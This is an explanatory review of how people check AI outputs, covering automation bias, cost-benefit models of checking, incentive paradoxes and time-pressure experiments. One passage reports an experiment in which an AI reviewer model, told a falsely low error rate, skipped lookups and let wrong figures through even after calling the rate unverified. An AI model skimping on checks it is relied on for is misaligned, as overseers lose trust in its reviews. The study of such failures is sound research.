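# Human review of opaque AI outputs under time pressure, heavy workload and poor documentation

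## What does a person do when reviewing an AI's output?

A person reviewing an AI's output checks it before anyone acts on it. A radiologist examines a scan on which software has marked a possible bleed, a programmer reads suggested code before adding it to a product, and a clerk checks figures that a language model has extracted from a company's accounts. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that many people now regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it can easily fail.

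The reviewer must accept, correct or reject an output before it takes effect. Other people oversee AI systems too. A developer may watch for a decline in accuracy over several weeks, and a compliance officer may enforce the terms of a contract. Gaube and colleagues place these jobs in separate layers of oversight. The reviewer works in the real-time layer, with one output on the screen and usually another waiting.

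### The steps of a review

Suppose a clerk at a credit insurer keeps a database of company results. An AI system fills in the fields from annual reports, and the clerk confirms each field. For one company, the AI has entered revenue for 2025 as €391.2 million. The correct figure is €412.6 million. The AI took the 2024 figure from the neighbouring column of the table.

The clerk first reads the number, year, currency and unit in the output, then compares them with what they expect. They remember this company as a steady business with sales of around 400 million, so 391.2 looks fine. If the AI had mistaken thousands for millions and entered 391,200 million, the clerk would have noticed the error without opening the annual report. To catch a plausible error, however, the clerk has to open the report, find the revenue line in the income statement, and check the entry against the figure and its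 column heading. After this check, the clerk accepts, corrects or rejects the entry.

The comparison can go wrong even when the clerk checks the report. The number "391.2" does appear there, so a clerk who searches for it will find it and may stop checking.

In practice, reviewers skip steps, merge them and go back. If the AI fills in the field before the clerk opens the report, the clerk has already seen 391.2 when forming an idea of a reasonable figure. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Assessing risk, which the basic steps leave out, means considering how much harm a wrong revenue figure would do.

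They also name three conditions for successful monitoring, and each can fail in the clerk's case. The relevant information has to be available, but the clerk may see the number without the report. The reviewer has to notice the information, but a column heading is easy to miss once it has scrolled off the screen. The reviewer also has to interpret it correctly, and a clerk who does not know that "restated" marks a revised figure from an earlier year may read the right heading and still choose the wrong column. To correct an error, the clerk also needs permission to change the field.

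### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, uses the word in this sense. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) uses it more broadly, to include handing over decisions that people should not delegate to a language model. The narrow sense has the advantage that experimenters can count cases of it. Underreliance is rejecting or changing an output that is right, as when the clerk changes a correct figure to a wrong one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) traces both failures to misjudgement. People accept wrong outputs when they overrate the system or underrate themselves, and reject right ones when they underrate the system or overrate themselves.

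This way of counting has limits. Passi and colleagues point out that most studies assume the truth is known and an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong, but a generated summary may contain nine sound sentences and one false one. Accepting a wrong output can also be a sensible decision. They cite an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person is sensible to accept the AI's answer, but in the rare case when it is wrong, counting by outcomes still classes the decision as overreliance.

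An older division of errors comes from research on automated aids in general. In *Automation*, a report on work for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes commission errors from omission errors. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. The clerk who confirms 391.2 makes a commission error. If the AI system instead highlighted doubtful fields in yellow and the clerk looked only at those, letting through a wrong figure without a highlight would be an omission error. Both are forms of overreliance. The older division does not cover underreliance, which is one reason to keep both sets of terms.

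A reviewer's overall score does not clearly show how much these errors matter. The table below compares three invented clerks who each review the same 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. In this example, clerks properly correct every error they catch, and any right figure they change becomes wrong.

| | Accepts everything | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90 | 88 | 83 |
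| Right outputs changed (underreliance) | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Final decisions that are right | 90% | 91% | 91% |

The bottom row shows aided accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's output in view. Clerk A scores 91% but lets through seven of the ten errors. Accepting all hundred outputs without reading them would score 90%. Clerk B also scores 91%, but catches eight errors and changes seven correct figures to wrong ones. Which clerk an employer should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

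Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of bad outputs as a signal detection problem, of the kind psychologists study when people try to pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory separates a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from that person's readiness to object. A common measure of the ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

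where H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer objects to, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Clerk A has H = 0.30 and F = 0.02, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. For clerk B the values are 0.80 and 0.08, and d′ is about 2.3. So clerk B is better at telling the outputs apart, and is also readier to object. A clerk who simply objected more often, with no better eye for errors, would catch more of them and spoil more good figures, and d′ would stay where it was.

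In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students handled 100 events in a simulated flight task. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the students without the aid. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the students without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate.

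### Where the idea of automation bias came from

In the 1990s, Skitka worked closely with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, to study how people use automated equipment. Airlines and regulators had automated much of the cockpit because so many accidents involved human error, and the two psychologists suspected that the new equipment was causing errors of its own. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to let a machine's suggestion replace one's own search for evidence. Skitka's report gives two possible explanations for commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong suggestion. People may never look for other information, or they may see it and give it too little weight. These two problems would presumably need different remedies.

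Related research dealt with complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of a machine that usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined research on complacency and automation bias in a single model based on attention. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

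Automation bias has also been studied in medicine, where clinical decision support systems give doctors warnings and suggested diagnoses. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. In pooled results, wrong advice from such a system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. They listed workload, task complexity and time constraint among the conditions that influence the bias. Research on modern AI uses the same concepts. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from the preceding decade, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* still sorts clinicians' mistakes with AI advice into commission and omission.

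### Cognitive load and time pressure

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. The clerk has to keep the number, the year and the unit in mind while scanning a dense table, and perhaps also remember whether the field calls for the whole group's revenue or the parent company's. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, report that automation bias is more closely linked to cognitive load than to multitasking itself, and that the harder it is to verify that a system is working correctly, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

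Nobody can observe load directly, so researchers infer it. Most often they ask. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA traces to Sandra Hart's work at Ames in the 1980s. In *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a review of research on people who work alongside robots, 25 of the 46 studies used it. Respondents rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. As Hart (2006) explains in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, they also go through the dimensions in pairs and choose the member of each pair that better fits their own idea of workload. Six dimensions make 15 pairs, and a dimension's weight is the number of times the respondent chooses it. The overall score is the weighted average:

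workload = (sum of weight × rating over the six dimensions) / 15

Many researchers drop the weights and average the raw ratings. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two methods, and their results were mixed.

Hart acknowledges that workload ratings may or may not move together with performance. A person can do well on a hard task but be exhausted by it, and a dull monitoring job that looks undemanding can produce very high ratings. Hart also notes that there is no agreed score above which workload is too high.

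Other measures don't rely on people's own reports. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* describes secondary-task tests, in which the participant does a second task alongside the main one. The clerk might press a key at every tone while checking figures, and slower or missed presses would suggest that the checking leaves little spare capacity. The review also covers physiological signs such as eye movements, heart activity and brain activity. Response times are the easiest evidence to collect, because software records them anyway, but they are ambiguous. Forty seconds on a field may mean careful checking or confusion, and two seconds may mean an easy case or no check at all.

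Time pressure, unlike mental load, means having less time than the reviewer would otherwise take, because of a deadline, a countdown or a quota. A clerk with a whole afternoon to review one badly organised report faces high load but no time pressure. If the same clerk had ten seconds to check each of a series of simple figures, the time pressure would be high even though each check was easy. The two often occur together because a short deadline forces a person to handle more information at once. The NASA-TLX has separate questions for them. As reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), mental demand concerns activities such as thinking, remembering and searching, while temporal demand concerns "time pressure" due to the pace of the task. Both ratings contribute to one overall score, so a study that reports only that score cannot show whether its participants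 found the work hard or merely rushed.

### What makes an output opaque

An output is opaque when the reviewer cannot see or follow the basis for it. One cause is that a large neural network computes its answer from billions of numerical parameters, and no clerk can work out the reason for an entry by reading them. But the reviewer's question is usually narrower than how the network works. The clerk wants to know whether 391.2 is the revenue for 2025, and a link to the right table would mostly settle that without explaining the network.

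Passi and colleagues illustrate the point with a maze example, also from Fok and Weld. An AI is shown a picture of a maze and answers "yes", there is a way through. To check this answer, a person must solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can just follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The network and its answer are the same in both cases, but the drawn path makes the answer easier to check.

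How opaque an output is depends partly on who reviews it. A page reference to a report in Japanese does not help a clerk who cannot read Japanese, and a ten-page calculation can be fully visible but too long to follow. An explanation that comes with an output may make that output less opaque. Documentation describes the system as a whole, so it cannot show where a particular figure came from. It might still tell a clerk that the system often confuses adjacent columns.

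Opacity can push people towards either error. Romeo and Conti describe a "black box effect", in which users trust a complex system less because they struggle to understand what it does. Generated text can instead encourage too much trust. Passi and colleagues report that users who find checking laborious often take an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs that it is accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. The clerk's figure comes without fluent prose, but the clerk can still only check it by doing the extraction again. With two hundred fields to confirm by the evening, the clerk will not do that for all of them.

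## How do reviewers decide how much to check?

A clerk who cannot redo two hundred extractions by the evening has to choose which ones to check, and how thoroughly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of relying on the AI. If so, overreliance depends partly on how much effort checking takes and how much benefit it brings, and should change when these do.

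### When a check pays

A simple version of this idea is that a check pays when

p × q × D > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, D is the cost of an error that escapes, and c is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, that a check takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and that each missed error creates 600 minutes of work later. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × 600 = 24 minutes of later work, so it is worth doing. If only 3% of outputs are wrong, it saves 14.4 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The break-even error rate is about 4.2%. A reviewer who believes that 1% of outputs are wrong will expect a check to save 4.8 minutes and will skip it. If the true rate is 5%, that reviewer loses an average of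 four minutes per skipped check, but will probably think that skipping saves time.

The formula leaves out the work of correcting an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes it in a fuller model, where a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong again. If redoing the task takes 60 minutes and always succeeds, catching an error saves 540 minutes instead of 600, and the check in the example is worth 21.6 minutes.

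Reviewers also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats this as a search problem, using mathematics from a 1946 US Navy report on search. If an error is present and takes k minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

Reviewers find most of the errors in the early minutes and fewer in each later minute. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work. At that point, the share of outputs that still contain an error is k / (D − R), where R is the time it takes to repair an error. With k = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, this share is 0.85%.

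The AI's error rate does not appear in that expression. The reviewer should check for about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and about 9 minutes at 5%, but in both cases 0.85% of outputs are released with errors. So a better AI saves this reviewer time without making the finished work more accurate, until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it fails under other curves.

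### How working conditions change the sum

The conditions that make review difficult affect different terms. The table starts from the example above and changes one condition at a time. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | What changes | Value of the check to the reviewer | Cost of the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 24 minutes | 20 minutes | Check |
| Time pressure | c rises to 30 | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | Skip |
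| Complex output | c rises to 30, q falls to 60% | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | Skip |
| Little knowledge of the field | q falls to 50% | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | Skip |
| Poor documentation | The reviewer believes p is 1% | 4.8 minutes | 20 minutes | Skip |

Under time pressure, a 20-minute check still takes 20 minutes, but the reviewer gives up more by doing it because they need that time for other outputs. Huang and colleagues instead model time pressure as a fixed time budget. In their model, a tight budget can rule out thorough checking, which pushes workers towards lighter checks or none.

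Poor documentation differs from time pressure and heavy workload because it leads reviewers to misjudge how much a check is worth. Skipping a check to meet a deadline may be the best use of the time available, even though more errors escape. But a reviewer who skips it because nobody has published the system's error rate is making a mistake by their own standards, which an accurate figure could correct. Poor documentation can also lead to too much checking, since a reviewer who mistakenly believes that 15% of outputs are wrong will value the same check at 72 minutes and spend far too long on it.

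So a skipped check is not in itself evidence of automation bias. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) points out that nobody can judge whether factory inspectors rely on a system too much without first defining how much checking would be best. For example, finding the one defective chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI system has missed may not be worth much effort.

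How much checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. An error that loses the insurer 600 minutes may leave the clerk with only an awkward conversation and an hour of rework. For the clerk, the check is then worth 0.05 × 0.80 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. Huang and colleagues base their model on this gap between the worker's stakes and the institution's, and show that AI can lower the value of a worker's output to an employer even when the worker is rational and unbiased.

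They also find that small differences in ability can produce large differences in behaviour. In the simple example, a 20-minute check is worthwhile only if it finds more than two thirds of errors, so a clerk who would find 68% checks everything, while a colleague who would find 65% checks nothing. In the fuller model, workers switch in a similarly abrupt way between doing a task by hand, giving it to the AI and checking the result, and giving it to the AI without a check. A worker who becomes slightly better at checking may do worse work, because they may stop doing the task by hand before they can check the AI well enough.

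This is all theoretical, but Huang and colleagues used 38 cases from one clinician in a radiology dataset to show how the model could be applied to real data. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. Under the model's assumptions, this clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.

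### When objecting takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested one part of this calculation by making it more work to object. In a task much like the clerk's, 2,784 online participants each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, attributed to an AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

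The experiment varied three things independently, which made eight groups. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to enter the right one. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored the remaining seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

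Participants who had to supply the right figure when they objected did so less often than those who only had to flag errors. They accepted more wrong figures, as the cost-and-benefit account implies, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly made people less ready to object. Survey respondents behave in the same way when they learn which answers bring follow-up questions and avoid giving them.

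Employers should worry about forms that make objecting tedious when a missed error does far more harm than a needless objection. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

The chance of finding an error also varied widely with the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, which is the mistake in the clerk's revenue field. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A single value of q therefore leaves out large differences between kinds of error. If a check that finds 80% of errors is worth 24 minutes, a check that finds 31% is worth 9.3 minutes.

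The bonus in Beck's study made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Perhaps participants were already doing their best on a task that was too hard for some of them. The bonus was also small. For someone with an average chance of winning, it was worth 7.5 pence across the whole task, or less than a penny a table. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when they raised the bonus for each correctly solved maze from $0.01 to $0.50, a much larger and more certain reward. Beck's result is compatible with theirs and does not show that reviewers are indifferent to pay.

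### When the reviewer has the error rate wrong

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer has a false idea of p. Lijo had Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 review drafts by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, and notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It does show what happens when a reviewer actually calculates whether the benefit of checking is worth the effort.

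Each draft contained nine financial figures about three companies, and at most one was wrong. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer followed the arithmetic closely. At 2%, about three quarters of reviews included no lookups. At 5%, where the two choices were nearly equal, 54% covered every line, and at 10% and above, all of them did. Almost no reviews covered only some of the lines, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the errors.

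Lijo then gave the reviewer model drafts of which 30% were wrong, but told it the rate was 3%. At 3%, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves an average of 18, so skipping it saves time. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, but always looked something up when the instructions gave the true rate. It missed wrong figures in 22.5% of the drafts, and in none when given the true rate. Understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

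The false rate made the reviewer model check less, but the model still corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one. Lijo also tried adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, which did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

Because the costs were in the instructions, the experiment cannot show that people would react as strongly. Some evidence from human participants supports the general direction. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, so reduced effort does not always come with excessive trust.

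An average error rate also does not show a reviewer which outputs to check. In the emissions experiment, participants spent 54 seconds on tables with wrong figures and 55 seconds on tables with right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on answers from language models, found no significant difference in how much participants checked right and wrong answers when they saw no measure of uncertainty. When they saw a measure for the whole answer, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Showing uncertainty for each token, a small piece of the model's text, did not produce such a difference. For the clerk, a warning on the doubtful fields would be more useful than knowing that 5% of all fields are wrong.

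In Lijo's search model, with the numbers used earlier, underestimating p loses a reviewer more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes that 1% of outputs are wrong when the true rate is 10% will look for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and will lose 33.5 minutes per output once the consequences of missed errors are counted. One who believes 10% when the truth is 1% loses only 7 minutes per output, through unnecessary checking. If nobody knows the error rate, a reviewer in this position does better to assume a high one.

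### Why vigilance costs more as the AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, describe a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system makes fewer errors, employers have to pay more to get someone to keep checking it carefully.

Suppose the insurer pays the clerk a bonus for every correct field, and each check takes effort the clerk values at €0.40. A check only affects the bonus if the AI has made an error and the clerk finds it. If checks catch 80% of errors (q = 80%), the bonus has to exceed €10 per field to make checking worthwhile for the clerk when 5% of fields are wrong, €50 when 1% are wrong and €500 when 0.1% are wrong. The insurer would pay this bonus on nearly every field, because nearly every field is already correct.

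Rewarding accuracy differently does not remove the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the expected payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the required payment grows at least as fast as 1/p. The proof covers bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. It assumes a rational worker whose pay cannot fall below zero, so the employer cannot fine the clerk for each missed error. Yin and colleagues avoid the result by planting known errors among the outputs and paying reviewers to catch them.

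Employers should sometimes let people stop checking as the error rate falls. With the figures in the first example, a 20-minute check is no longer worthwhile below an error rate of 4.2%, so the insurer should be glad to drop it. The difficulty arises when a missed error would cause the employer a very large loss. If the insurer would lose 1,000 hours, a 20-minute check is still worthwhile at an error rate of 0.05%, but the clerk, who bears little of that loss, has almost no reason to make it.

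According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms in this position may delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last option can work in the formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, where a weaker algorithm can produce better combined results than a stronger one because people stay attentive. Cachon's advice in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* includes making inspection faster and easier, which lowers c in the formula and therefore the bonus the clerk needs.

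These arguments hold q fixed as p falls. This probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors, since people also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Habits, attitudes and first impressions

Few reviewers know their system's error rate, and hardly any calculate whether a check is worthwhile before starting it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suppose that people subconsciously weigh the pros and cons, and settle for a result that seems good enough. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents mentioned the same considerations. One checked links when the task was consequential, another wanted to know how often AI is wrong, and a third complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

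Other behaviour fits the formula less well. A reviewer who expects 5% of figures to be wrong should raise that estimate after seeing three wrong figures in a row, which would happen only once in 8,000 times at that rate. But in the emissions experiment, participants later performed about as well whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. They may already have had firm opinions of AI, or they may have examined every table afresh. Any who missed the early errors couldn't have learned from them. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses, so first impressions may still matter elsewhere.

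Participants' general attitudes to AI mattered more than anything else the researchers measured about them. The researchers had attitude scores for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants, based on six questions about AI and automation answered a week before the task. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Those favourable towards AI accepted more wrong ones. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Suspicion also helped accuracy because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If 95% of outputs were right, the same suspicion would lead reviewers to reject more correct figures.

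Attitudes could be modelled as a starting guess about p. Experience should then correct that guess, but a reviewer's experience depends on how much they check. Suppose the clerk opens the report for the first ten fields and finds every figure right. With an error rate of 5%, this happens about 60% of the time. By Lijo's standard, the clerk would need 71 correct fields in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point of 4.2%. After ten, the clerk may already be in the habit of opening the report only when a figure looks strange. The clerk would then miss every error that looks plausible and go on thinking that the system makes hardly any mistakes.

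## Does time pressure make reviewers accept more wrong outputs?

A clerk who must confirm two hundred fields by evening has good reason to skip checks, which should let more errors through. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI, calls the evidence that time pressure raises reliance "robust". To test the measure, the researchers gave people either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools. They reasoned that a valid measure should give higher scores to the people with one hour.

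But a person can rely more on an AI without accepting more of its errors. A clerk who stops second-guessing figures that look odd but are right will accept more outputs and do better work. An experiment therefore has to count accepted wrong outputs separately from accepted correct ones. In most experiments that vary the time available, hurried people rely more on the AI, but the results differ on whether they also accept more errors.

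### How far people move towards the AI's answer

When the output is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degree. They ask a person for a first estimate, show the AI's estimate, and ask for a final one. The weight of advice is then

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 50%, and revises the estimate to 42%. The weight of advice is (42 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.6. A pathologist who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1.

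The weight does not measure whether the change made the estimate more accurate. This pathologist has cut their error from 15 points to 3 if the true figure is 45%, but raised it from 5 points to 17 if the true figure is 25%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that puts a reasonable weight for honest, independent advice at about 0.5 and the typical weight at about 0.3.

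The formula also gives no value when the first estimate equals the advice. It goes below 0 when a person moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a variant that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left between the final answer and the advice. The variant also gives 0.6 for the pathologist above, but it ignores direction. If the pathologist had reacted to the AI's 50% by going down from 30% to 20%, the plain formula would give −0.5, while the variant would give 0.25, as if they had partly followed the advice.

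Rosbach and colleagues used this variant in an experiment with 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise.

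The pathologists gave the AI more weight when hurried, but they did not switch from a right estimate to a wrong one more often. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. Without the countdown, a pathologist who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 assessments, or about 7%. The count was the same with the countdown.

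After these reversals, final estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but the evidence for this is weak. Average reliance rose by only 0.06 in weight of advice, which can move an estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 by at most 6 points, so it cannot explain a gap of 8.4. Reliance may have risen more in these cases, but there were only 19 with the countdown and 19 without, and their errors varied widely, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

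Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI. A pathologist who looks at the same image twice, two weeks apart, may give two different answers, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI.

### Counting the errors that people accept

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people a task like a passport officer's. Participants saw two face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether both showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

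Participants changed their answers for 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. The difference was significant, but it doesn't necessarily mean that hurried people deferred more. With less time, their first answers were worse, so they disagreed more often with a system that was nearly always right. The reported averages imply that first answers were wrong for about 37% of pairs at two seconds and 32% at ten. That is a relative increase of about 15%, compared with 20% for changed answers, so most of the extra switching could come from people having more mistakes to correct.

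When the system was wrong about a pair, it reduced people's accuracy at every time limit, by 44% of the starting value at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The differences between these falls were not significant. However, the system made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so each participant had two chances per time limit to accept one. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been too few to detect a real effect. The result is compatible with either no increase in accepted errors under time pressure or a fairly large one.

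Participants were most likely to abandon a right answer when they were unsure of it. On pairs where the system was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had called their first answer a guess and 7% of the time if they had called it definite.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest rise in overreliance. Participants played doctors who choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to the symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no clock, while others saw a timer for the whole session and another for the suggested 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed.

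People who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle adopted 41% of poor recommendations when they had no timers and 59% when they did. Two in five recommendations were poor, so this experiment had a much better chance of detecting a change than one with two errors per block. But "poor" includes the second-best medicines, which pass a quick check because they do treat the symptoms, so part of the rise may reflect people settling for an adequate answer.

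In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are only slightly better than chance at this, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants judged each review, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. They earned $0.50 for each correct answer, but in one condition only if they answered within 30 seconds.

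The researchers measured how often people used correct AI advice to fix a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong. Among people who saw an explanation with the verdict, both rates fell under the time limit, most clearly when ChatGPT had written the explanation. These people lost some of their ability to tell good advice from bad. Simply trusting the AI more should have raised the first rate and lowered the second. Among people who saw no explanation, the time limit hardly changed the use of correct advice, but they gave up correct answers more often.

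The limit left enough time for most reviews. People averaged about 30 seconds per review without it and 20 with it, leaving a third of their time unused. A visible clock can evidently make people hurry more than the deadline requires. One participant described relying on the AI's decision in the timed cases but looking for typing mistakes and missing punctuation in the others.

Haduong and Smith also ran a condition with no time limit in which each wrong answer cost participants $0.80. With this penalty, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed. They had little idea how to recognise a fake review, and thinking for longer didn't teach them. Extra time may still help reviewers who have a way to check the output, such as the clerk, who can open the annual report.

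### What happens when the clock runs out

Deadlines also produce outcomes that nobody decided on, which complicates the results of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Participants worked on short reasoning problems designed to bring a wrong answer quickly to mind. In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and a confident wrong answer to others.

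People working alone answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for only about half of the problems, but when they did and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. They had unlimited time, and this rate was already so high that a deadline could not raise it much.

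In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had to answer each problem within 30 seconds. Accuracy on problems where the chatbot was available was 38.9% with the deadline and 51.9% without it. People who consulted the chatbot adopted 72.3% of its wrong answers with the deadline and 74.6% without it. They adopted 67.4% of its right answers with the deadline and 80.3% without it. The deadline seems to have made people less likely to use good advice, but its effects on good and bad advice did not differ significantly.

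Shaw and Nave scored an unanswered problem as wrong, so the fall in accuracy reflects both wrong answers and missing ones. If a quarter of the problems went unanswered and accuracy on the rest stayed at 51.9%, overall accuracy would be 0.75 × 51.9% = 38.9%, which is the reported figure. Timeouts may have been less common than that, but accuracy can fall by 13 points without anyone accepting more wrong answers.

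Timeouts can also distort the comparison between people who trust the AI and people who check it. Someone who accepts a wrong answer at once will finish within 30 seconds, while someone who doubts it and starts working through the problem is more likely to run out of time. If that happens, both score zero, although only the first person accepted the error.

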